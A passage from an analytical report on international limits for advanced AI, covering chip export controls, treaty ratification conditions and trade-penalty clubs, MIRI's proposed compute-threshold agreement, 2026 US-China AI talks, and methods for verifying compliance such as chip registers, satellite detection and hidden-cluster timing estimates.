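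China is an unfavourable case. It is a large adversary that can retaliate, and a demand to stop developing advanced AI would require a major change of policy. The study found that demands for such changes succeeded 30 per cent of the time, even against much weaker countries. Pape's figure would make success very unlikely.

However, export controls don't require China to change its policy. A Chinese factory without an immersion machine makes fewer advanced chips whatever Beijing decides. To deny China the machines, the United States has to coerce only the suppliers, who are easier targets.

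### Pressure on behalf of a general limit

If the United States limited its own AI chips and wanted the same limit everywhere, it would again start with the suppliers, and it would have considerable leverage over the factories. TSMC makes chips for phones, cars and much else, so it would lose far more if American companies stopped supporting its machines than if it stopped making the fastest AI chips. The foreign direct product rule might therefore stop TSMC and Samsung from making such chips for foreign buyers, even if their governments disagreed. But US export rules cover only goods going to other countries, so Congress would need to pass a separate law to stop the factories from shipping to American customers, who buy most of the chips.

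A general limit on advanced chips would cost suppliers much more than the present controls do. ASML now risks at most the 20 per cent of its revenue that comes from China. If the limit also removed half of its other sales, ASML would lose another 40 per cent of its revenue. Taiwan and South Korea would have to give up their most profitable products, so they would no longer be facing a modest request. They can now sell the chips that China can't buy to other customers, and they would lose that compensation too.

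A general limit would be easier to defend in other ways. Nobody could accuse the United States of selling what it told others not to sell. Trade restrictions also tend to be easier to justify under trade law when a country applies the same rule to itself. From the late 1980s, the United States required its shrimp boats to fit devices that let sea turtles escape from nets, and then banned shrimp from countries without similar protection. The World Trade Organization ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, but in 2001 it accepted a more flexible version backed by serious efforts to negotiate.

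China might resist a limit less if it also bound the United States, because giving way would not leave China weaker than its rival. On Drezner's account, this removes one of the main reasons adversaries refuse. But China would have to believe that the United States was really keeping to the limit, and years of controls designed to hold China back have given it reasons to doubt that.

A chip limit that applies to every country would need China's consent, because it would fail if China kept advancing with Huawei's chips while everyone else stopped. Denying China more chipmaking machines doesn't require its consent and would slow it down. But each year of denial also gives Chinese toolmakers more customers and practice, which leaves the United States with less leverage to negotiate a general limit.

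Britain spent decades forcing other countries to accept a rule it had first imposed on itself. It banned its own slave trade in 1807, which left its sugar colonies facing competitors who could still import enslaved workers. It then used treaties, payments and its navy to suppress other countries' slave trades. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

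Britain's results depended on how strong the other country was. Brazil outlawed the slave trade in 1831 but barely enforced the law until 1850, when British warships entered its ports and seized slave ships there. The United States, which Britain could not coerce in this way, refused to let the Royal Navy search American ships until 1862. Britain could keep up the pressure for decades because its economy and navy stayed ahead throughout. By most estimates, the American lead in AI is less than a year, so the United States might not be able to press other countries for as long.

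## Agreements that make one country's restraint depend on others

A country can also promise to restrain itself on condition that the rivals behind it do the same. It then doesn't need to stay strong enough to coerce them. Treaties on nuclear tests, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer include such conditions, and researchers have drafted several similar agreements for AI.

### Promises that bind only when others join

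Most treaties take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. States that ratified early therefore had no duties under it until the countries that consumed most of the chemicals were bound too.

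A condition like this changes the two-country race that Carlsmith described. In that example, a country's worst result, worth 0.20, came from holding back while its rival rushed. That can't happen if a treaty binds neither country until both have ratified it. Ratifying is worth 0.675 if the rival also ratifies and 0.35 if it doesn't. Refusing is worth 0.35 either way, so a country can ratify first without having to trust its rival to follow.

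A government that thinks every risk is a tenth as large would also ratify, though with little to gain, because it values joint restraint at 0.74 and a race at 0.71. Ratifying and then racing in secret would be worth more to it, at 0.95. The condition removes the fear of being the only one to join, but it doesn't prevent cheating afterwards.

Negotiators can also set the condition badly. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, any of which can block it. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, which used its position to win European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

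An AI treaty would have to name the countries whose membership is essential, rather than take effect once its members held a set share of computing power. By one estimate, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. A threshold of two thirds of the leading laboratories' computing power could therefore bind the United States alone, which the condition should prevent.

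### When joining pays

Once a treaty exists, a country that considers only its own interests will join if

cost of compliance < benefits reserved for members + penalties avoided

The safety that other members provide doesn't appear in the formula, because a country enjoys it whether it joins or not. This is why treaties without rewards or penalties attract free riders. (A country also gets some safety from its own restraint. This is a small amount for a minor developer, but might be a large one for China or the United States.)

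Suppose five countries are deciding whether to join a club. Each member receives benefits worth $2 billion a year, such as access to chips and advanced models, and imposes trade penalties that cost every outsider $2 billion.

| Country | Yearly cost of compliance | Other members needed before it joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3 billion | 1 |
| B | $3.5 billion | 1 |
| C | $5 billion | 2 |
| D | $7 billion | 3 |
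| E | $12 billion | 6 |

No country joins a club with no members, because the $2 billion in benefits doesn't cover any country's costs. But if A and B sign a treaty that takes effect when both have ratified it, joining is worth $4 billion to each of them. With two members in the club, joining is worth $6 billion to C, so it joins, and then D does too. Joining is worth only $10 billion to E, which is less than its costs, so it stays out. The four members could bring E in by raising their penalties to more than $2.5 billion each, or by paying it slightly more than $2 billion a year. They could ignore E if it is a minor economy, but not if it is one of two countries able to build the most dangerous systems.

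Penalties count in this calculation only if joining ends them. US export controls harm China considerably, but China can't escape them by adopting any safety rule, so they give it no reason to adopt one. The United States could turn them into an incentive by offering to relax them in return for restraint, but that would conflict with their present purpose of keeping China behind.

### Nordhaus's climate club

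In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how large the penalties need to be. He modelled a world of 15 regions in which members of a club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. Each region compares what it would gain and lose by joining, and Nordhaus used the model to search for a membership that no region or group of regions wants to change.

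Without a tariff, no club with worthwhile emissions cuts lasted, because each member did better by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve most of the possible gains. At $100, even the highest tariff tested, 10 per cent, left the club well short of full membership.

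Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because a charge on only the carbon used to make them would be too weak. Much of a country's carbon comes from power stations and other sources that don't export anything. He assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and acknowledged that countries would need to change trade law to allow the tariff. The European Union's carbon border charge, which began to apply fully in January 2026, is the weaker kind, so nobody has yet tested his tariff.

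His results at different carbon prices are the most useful for AI. A duty to test and report on models costs little, like a low carbon price, and modest penalties might persuade most countries to adopt it. A halt would cost far more. If a country's exports to club members are worth 20 per cent of its national income, a 10 per cent tariff can cost it at most about 2 per cent of that income. The tariff won't persuade a government to join if it expects advanced AI to add more than that. Such a government might join if it feared the technology, or if the club could deny it something worth more than trade, such as chips.

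### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

The Montreal Protocol used penalties of this kind, and it also restrained the countries that made it. From 1990, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans, from non-members. From 1993, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members, and they later banned imports of non-members' products containing them, including refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-members that met the Protocol's limits could be exempted.

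These measures reduced leakage as well as free riding. A CFC producer gained little by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty if it could no longer sell to members. As membership grew, outsiders had fewer markets and suppliers. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this created a tipping point, after which countries joined because most others had, and members seldom had to carry out the threat to restrict trade.

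Poorer countries also received help. Those that used only small amounts of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay for the change. They promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty, and its members have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals.

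It is hard to say how much the trade measures contributed to this success, because the fund and falling costs also helped. The economics were also unusually favourable. Barrett reproduces estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that compliance would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to the country would be about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, and $3.6 trillion if others acted too. The United States, as the largest producer, therefore had a strong reason to act first. Chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes, and people could give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

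A limit on advanced AI has none of these advantages. MIRI expects the United States to gain only about six months by stopping alone, and no substitute gives a country the benefits of superintelligence without the danger. Chips are usefully similar to CFCs in that both are physical goods from a small number of factories. A club can withhold chips from outsiders much more easily than it can recognise goods made with the help of AI. The Montreal Protocol's members had the same difficulty with goods that were made using CFCs but no longer contained any, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that banning such goods was not feasible.

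### Consensus and the Wassenaar Arrangement

An agreement also needs a way to change its rules as technology advances. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, requires every member to consent to changes. Its 42 member states coordinate export controls on weapons and civilian technology with military uses. The aim is to keep sensitive goods from dangerous buyers, so members don't have to give up using them. They agree on a common list each year, and each applies it under its own law. Unlike members of CoCom, the arrangement's Cold War predecessor, they can't veto each other's exports.

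Russia belongs to the arrangement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and became a main target of export controls, Western governments found it increasingly difficult to add important technologies to the list. China and Taiwan are not members, so even a perfect list would not bind Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories.

Governments that wanted faster action negotiated outside the wider multilateral process. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan negotiated their 2023 controls on chipmaking machines among themselves. In September 2024 the US government imposed new controls on quantum computers and some chip technology, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. The exemption works as a small club, in which governments that match the US rules get easier trade with the United States for their companies.

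Deadlock would weaken a general limit on computing faster than it weakens an ordinary control list. If software efficiency triples each year and members can't agree to lower a training threshold, after two years the threshold allows models that would have needed nine times as much computing two years earlier. Negotiators could prevent this by writing a yearly reduction into the original text. A member that wanted to stop the threshold from falling would then need everyone else's consent, whereas under ordinary consensus rules it could keep the threshold high by objecting.

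### Certification, benefit sharing and a global cap

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the design closest to existing trade rules. A new international organisation would set standards for regulating AI and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. It would not certify companies or individual models. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

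Civil aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency sets safety standards, and the United States stops airlines from opening new American routes if their home country's oversight falls short. Governments can accept this approach more easily because they don't have to admit foreign inspectors to their companies. But Trager and colleagues left out military AI to make agreement more likely, so a country could move its most dangerous work into a military programme that uses the same chips.

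*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on rewards. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits with members (especially those that agree not to develop frontier AI themselves), and preventing non-members from undercutting the arrangement. They would stop non-members mainly through export controls on chips and better protection of AI models against theft.

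Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes can help the recipient build weapons. India made plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI club could reduce this danger by giving members access to models or rented computing power instead of chips, because it could later cut off that access. Members might value access less than chips for the same reason. O'Keefe's club also combines limits on its members with export controls on outsiders. If China stayed outside, the export controls would have to slow it at least as much as the club's rules slowed its members, or the members would fall behind.

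*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes the simplest rule: every member would ban the training of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. The cap would bind leaders and followers alike. Members would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate over an agency to enforce the treaty. Leaving the agency to later talks makes the treaty easier to sign, but whether members kept to the cap would depend largely on the agency's powers.

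### MIRI's agreement

MIRI has written the most detailed and most restrictive design. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds a ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Without this lower limit, a developer could keep improving a model already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

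These thresholds are very low by current standards. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and even DeepSeek's R1, known for its modest training costs, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic. Their proposal would still let people use existing AI models.

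Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, a cluster at that limit would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore take years to break the main ban, but it could break the post-training ban within a year.

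A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to the thresholds. Its director could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each monitored training run would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors.

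Requiring unanimity is less of a problem with two members than with 42. The agreement fails if either the United States or China rejects it, so a formal veto adds little to the power each already has. But the council also approves short-notice inspections, and if those decisions must also be unanimous, a suspected member could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting such inspections proceed unless three quarters of its council votes to stop them. MIRI's proposal relies partly on each country's intelligence services to make up for this weakness.

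Countries would have reasons to join besides fear of superintelligence. Members could offer them security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses. Members would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would ban AI services from outside. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans. If a state or company still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, use military force.

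A country could leave only after giving 12 months' notice, and the other members could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A longer notice period helps only if the departing country cooperates or the others can compel it, and neither would be likely if that country were China or the United States.

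### How many countries each limit needs

The number of countries an agreement needs depends on what it limits. Any country with enough chips and skilled people can train a model, so even one such country outside the agreement can undo a limit on training. The number of countries able to do this grows quickly as the limit falls. The table's figures are based on a 100-day run on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and a price of about $31,000 per chip, derived from MIRI's estimate for 16 H100s.

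| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | $900,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP needs the consent of the United States, China and the limited number of other countries that could host a billion-dollar cluster, including Malaysia and others that now rent computing to foreign developers. A limit of 10^24 needs almost everyone, since most governments and many companies could raise $9 million. The United States and China might start alone, but Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last only a couple of years before someone else reaches the same point. A cluster threshold needs much the same membership, because it applies wherever the chips are.

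Chip production is different because each stage depends on the one before it, so one willing country can hold back all the rest if it controls a stage with no substitute. The Netherlands, for example, could on its own stop deliveries of new extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, although factories would keep using the ones they have.

For a limit on the supply of advanced chips to work quickly, five governments would probably have to take part: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. They control most of the design, manufacturing, memory and essential chipmaking machines. Together they could limit supply to well over a hundred other countries without asking those countries to sign an agreement. The limit would have to cover the number of chips as well as their speed, or factories could make more slower chips instead.

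China is the exception, because it has its own designers and factories. McGuire projects that Huawei will produce about 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. That is a small amount at today's level of production, but if the five governments stopped all production of fast chips, Huawei would become the main source of new ones, and every developer who bought them would help pay for its expansion. The five governments could therefore slow AI hardware for some years without China, but a lasting limit would need China to join.

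A supply limit also leaves existing chips in place. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, several hundred times what a developer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The five governments could slow the growth of AI computing, but they couldn't stop large training runs soon without the cooperation of the countries where the chips are. This is why MIRI wants to limit both chips and training, and why its agreement begins with the two countries that have the most chips and the most leading developers, rather than the five that supply chips.

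### Leaders, followers and cheats

The United States leads in AI, so it has more to lose from a halt than China does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that giving up this lead is a drawback of their proposed agreement. Whether the loss is acceptable depends mostly on how dangerous the American government thinks AI is.

In Carlsmith's example, joint restraint is worth 0.675 to a country, while winning the race is worth 0.50 because of the risk of extinction. Even a country certain to win would therefore do better by agreeing to restraint. If every risk were a tenth as large, racing would be the better choice, even for a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning.

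| Outcome | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Agreement that favours neither | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement that preserves some of the lead | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The leader rejects the second outcome, as it would whenever it put its chance of winning above about 57 per cent. In the third outcome, the surviving world is worth 0.9 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower, instead of 0.75 to each, and both prefer this to racing. Some terms may therefore suit both countries even if neither is very worried, but they would have to be unequal.

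The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. In return, the two countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ratio held for more than a decade, but Japanese nationalists resented it, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An AI agreement could set similar ratios for chips or training. China might accept a lower limit than the United States for a few years, but it would probably find a permanent one much harder to accept.

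President Trump's statements fit the table's description of a leader who thinks the danger is small. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was far ahead, CBS News reported. He also accused China of wanting to stop American progress. If he is right about China, its preference also fits the table, because a follower gains most from an agreement that treats both sides equally.

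Cheating is a greater danger when governments doubt the risk. Take two equal countries that both think the risks are a tenth as large. Secret racing is worth 0.95 to a cheat if nobody notices, and 0.71 if the other country notices in time and resumes the race on equal terms. Honest restraint is worth 0.74, so cheating is the better choice unless a country expects at least an 86 per cent chance of discovery. If discovery also brought sanctions that lowered the cheat's payoff by 0.2, a chance of about 47 per cent would be enough to deter it. Penalties can make up for imperfect inspections, but only if the other members are willing to impose them.

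### Concentrated power and the use of force

A council of two countries would decide how much computing everyone else could use. It could refuse training runs that might help a rival's economy, or keep the thresholds low after the danger had passed. Other countries could resent this, as some have resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Those five still have them. MIRI's agreement is fairer in that the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else, and the council could admit other powerful states. But neither founder would have to admit anyone, and test results that show how dangerous new models are would usually stay secret.

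China has officially opposed arrangements like this. UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reports that its foreign ministry has urged countries not to form exclusive groups in AI. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that in September the ministry called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. That position would make it hard for China to join a club founded by the United States and its allies. It would also make joining a council of two awkward, although China might find a seat with a veto more attractive than its public statements suggest.

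The most serious objection is to the provisions on military force. Under MIRI's terms, members could attack a facility only in an emergency or after other measures had failed. They would have to limit harm to bystanders, explain the attack publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that states would consider such attacks anyway if they believed a rival project threatened their survival, and that agreed rules and inspections would make attacks rarer.

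A country that never signed would not have agreed to any of this, and international law generally allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the United Nations Security Council. Attacks can also backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq began a larger and better-hidden nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. A country could disperse computing clusters more easily than reactors.

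Force would be most useful against a small state and least useful against the United States and China, the two countries best able to build superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent. Between them, the agreement would depend on each believing that if it cheated, the other would start racing again. That might be enough while both governments are afraid, but the protection would be weak if either lost that fear.

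### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not publicly discussed limits on computing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of the countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

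The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Washington could use it to explain that this was not an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

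The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. A treaty banning superintelligence would need a much narrower definition than the White House's, which covers every chatbot.

Bessent said before the November talks that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, said that Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, but that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The same confidence that makes a leader willing to set up a hotline also makes a treaty seem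 less necessary to him.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, and that the United States was tightening its limits on chips and rented computing.

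China's account was vaguer. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, it mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but he didn't say whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the understanding.

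UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set the separate AI dialogue for 27 November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published results from the session by early December.

MIRI has described a gradual path to its agreement, which gives a rough measure of how far the United States and China have come. In the first stage, the two countries would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips and research. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits that each could verify. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage. Neither country has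 announced the first-stage promise or a plan to warn the other of training runs. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

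## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A country that holds back its AI development under an agreement needs to know that its rivals are holding back too. How easily it can check depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors could check a limit on chip design at the few factories that make advanced chips. To check a limit on clusters, they would have to know where the chips are, and to check a limit on training, they would also have to know what the chips are being used for.

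Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the checks in eight proposals for international control of AI. They expect that governments could track new chips and supervise known data centres even under a strict limit, but that finding hidden data centres would become infeasible as the limit fell. A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. A system of checks is therefore about as strong as its weakest part, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND.

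### Factory records and chip registers

Inspectors could check a chip's design by taking samples from a factory and measuring their speed, much as American laboratories must now do for H200 exports to China. AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. Changing a design in secret would be difficult. A manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that a change to a chip's mask, the template for printing its circuits, normally needs several approvals and becomes known to many employees.

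Production records would show how many chips a factory had made. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow memory and processor dies through packaging, testing and assembly. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants and weigh the vehicles leaving, though a missile is much easier to recognise from the outside than a fast chip.

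Factory inspections miss chips made before the inspectors arrived and chips made in secret factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a factory capable of making frontier AI chips. Hiding one would become easier if less advanced chips were enough to break the agreement.

A register could record each chip's owner and location from when it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to submit a register of all clusters above its limit of 16 H100s. They would have to update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A chip reported as broken would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

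*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 methods of monitoring and control, and rates a chip register as feasible with ordinary engineering work and no new research. A register can show that a chip is missing but not where it went. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed had the same limitation.

### Locating and inspecting chips

Servers at known sites could help verify a chip's location by timing its replies to electronic challenges. No signal travels faster than light, so a correct reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The H100 already contains security hardware that could support this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

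The method is close to ready for use with cooperative owners. Uncooperative owners could refuse the software update that existing chips would need, or extract a chip's secret key and use it to reply from another location. A chip that stops replying may have broken down or been moved to a hidden cluster.

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, seal equipment and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. However, inspectors need to know which buildings to visit, and they can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

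### Satellites, electricity and people

Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a large data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

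In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They treat 10 MW as the approximate limit of satellite detection, but caution that this figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellite images can also be used to check what companies declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. In both cases, the images did not match commercial announcements.

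Electricity records can reveal data centres because they draw steady power day and night, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and paper mills do too. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators would also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could block.

All of this becomes harder when someone is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Underground or disguised buildings are more likely than data centres on the seabed, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

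Employees may reveal secret projects that satellites miss. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with its Gemini models, so many people would have to keep quiet about a secret project on that scale. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the checks that governments could start soonest. But a government could restrict a project to a small, closely watched team, and this will become easier as AI does more of the work.

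### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a country hides a cluster of H100s and runs it continuously at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip then performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so

days needed = training limit ÷ (number of chips × 3.4 × 10^19)

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
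| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s, well below the size satellites can detect, could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month but would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Satellites are therefore of little help in enforcing MIRI's ceiling but fairly useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

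Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which would divide every time in the table by 2.5. The 1,000 chips would then reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days.

If the chips were twice as fast, all these times would halve, and 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The cluster would be no easier to find if each chip used the same power, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing speed. If speed per watt keeps growing by about 55 per cent a year, the computing power that fits below 10 MW will double roughly every 19 months.

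A limit on chips' computing per watt would stop this growth. Even if it barely slowed AI development, it could make a training limit easier to enforce by keeping undetectable clusters from becoming more powerful. Better software could still reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs.

A developer could also divide a training run among several small sites. Newer training methods make this more practical because they need much less communication between chips. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can work for the largest training runs. If they can, ten sites with 1,000 H100s each might do almost as much training as one site with 10,000, and each would be too small to recognise in satellite images.

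### The chips that already exist

A rule on new chips does not cover existing ones, and inspectors would struggle to find them all. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but located only about 15 per cent of the total in its survey of large data centres. The survey did not cover smaller sites, and further work could trace many of the remaining chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted for after that work, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000.

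Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would still matter as factories produce more and better ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also reject a purely voluntary register, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back. Remote monitoring can't yet replace a search, since owners could disable or bypass it if inspectors didn't know where the chips were.

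MIRI's plan requires governments to find existing clusters and bring them under supervision, starting with the largest. It would cover clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. Officials would find clusters through sales records, interviews with data-centre builders, and payments to owners who come forward. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s would have to move them to supervised buildings, but would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

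Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they hold most of the world's AI chips. The deadline for the smallest clusters is much less realistic. The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100s into declared facilities, but MIRI's own schedule allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to find because their sales records may end with a front company.

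### Checking what chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a cluster, the surest way to prevent forbidden training is to switch the chips off and keep monitoring them. MIRI would require this wherever other checks were inadequate. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but let people keep using existing models, because conventional training needs much faster links than answering users' questions does. New methods for training across distant sites make this option less reliable.

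Software can often detect AI training from a cluster's use of power, memory and network links. In one study, it identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the method usable now where the data centre cooperates, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

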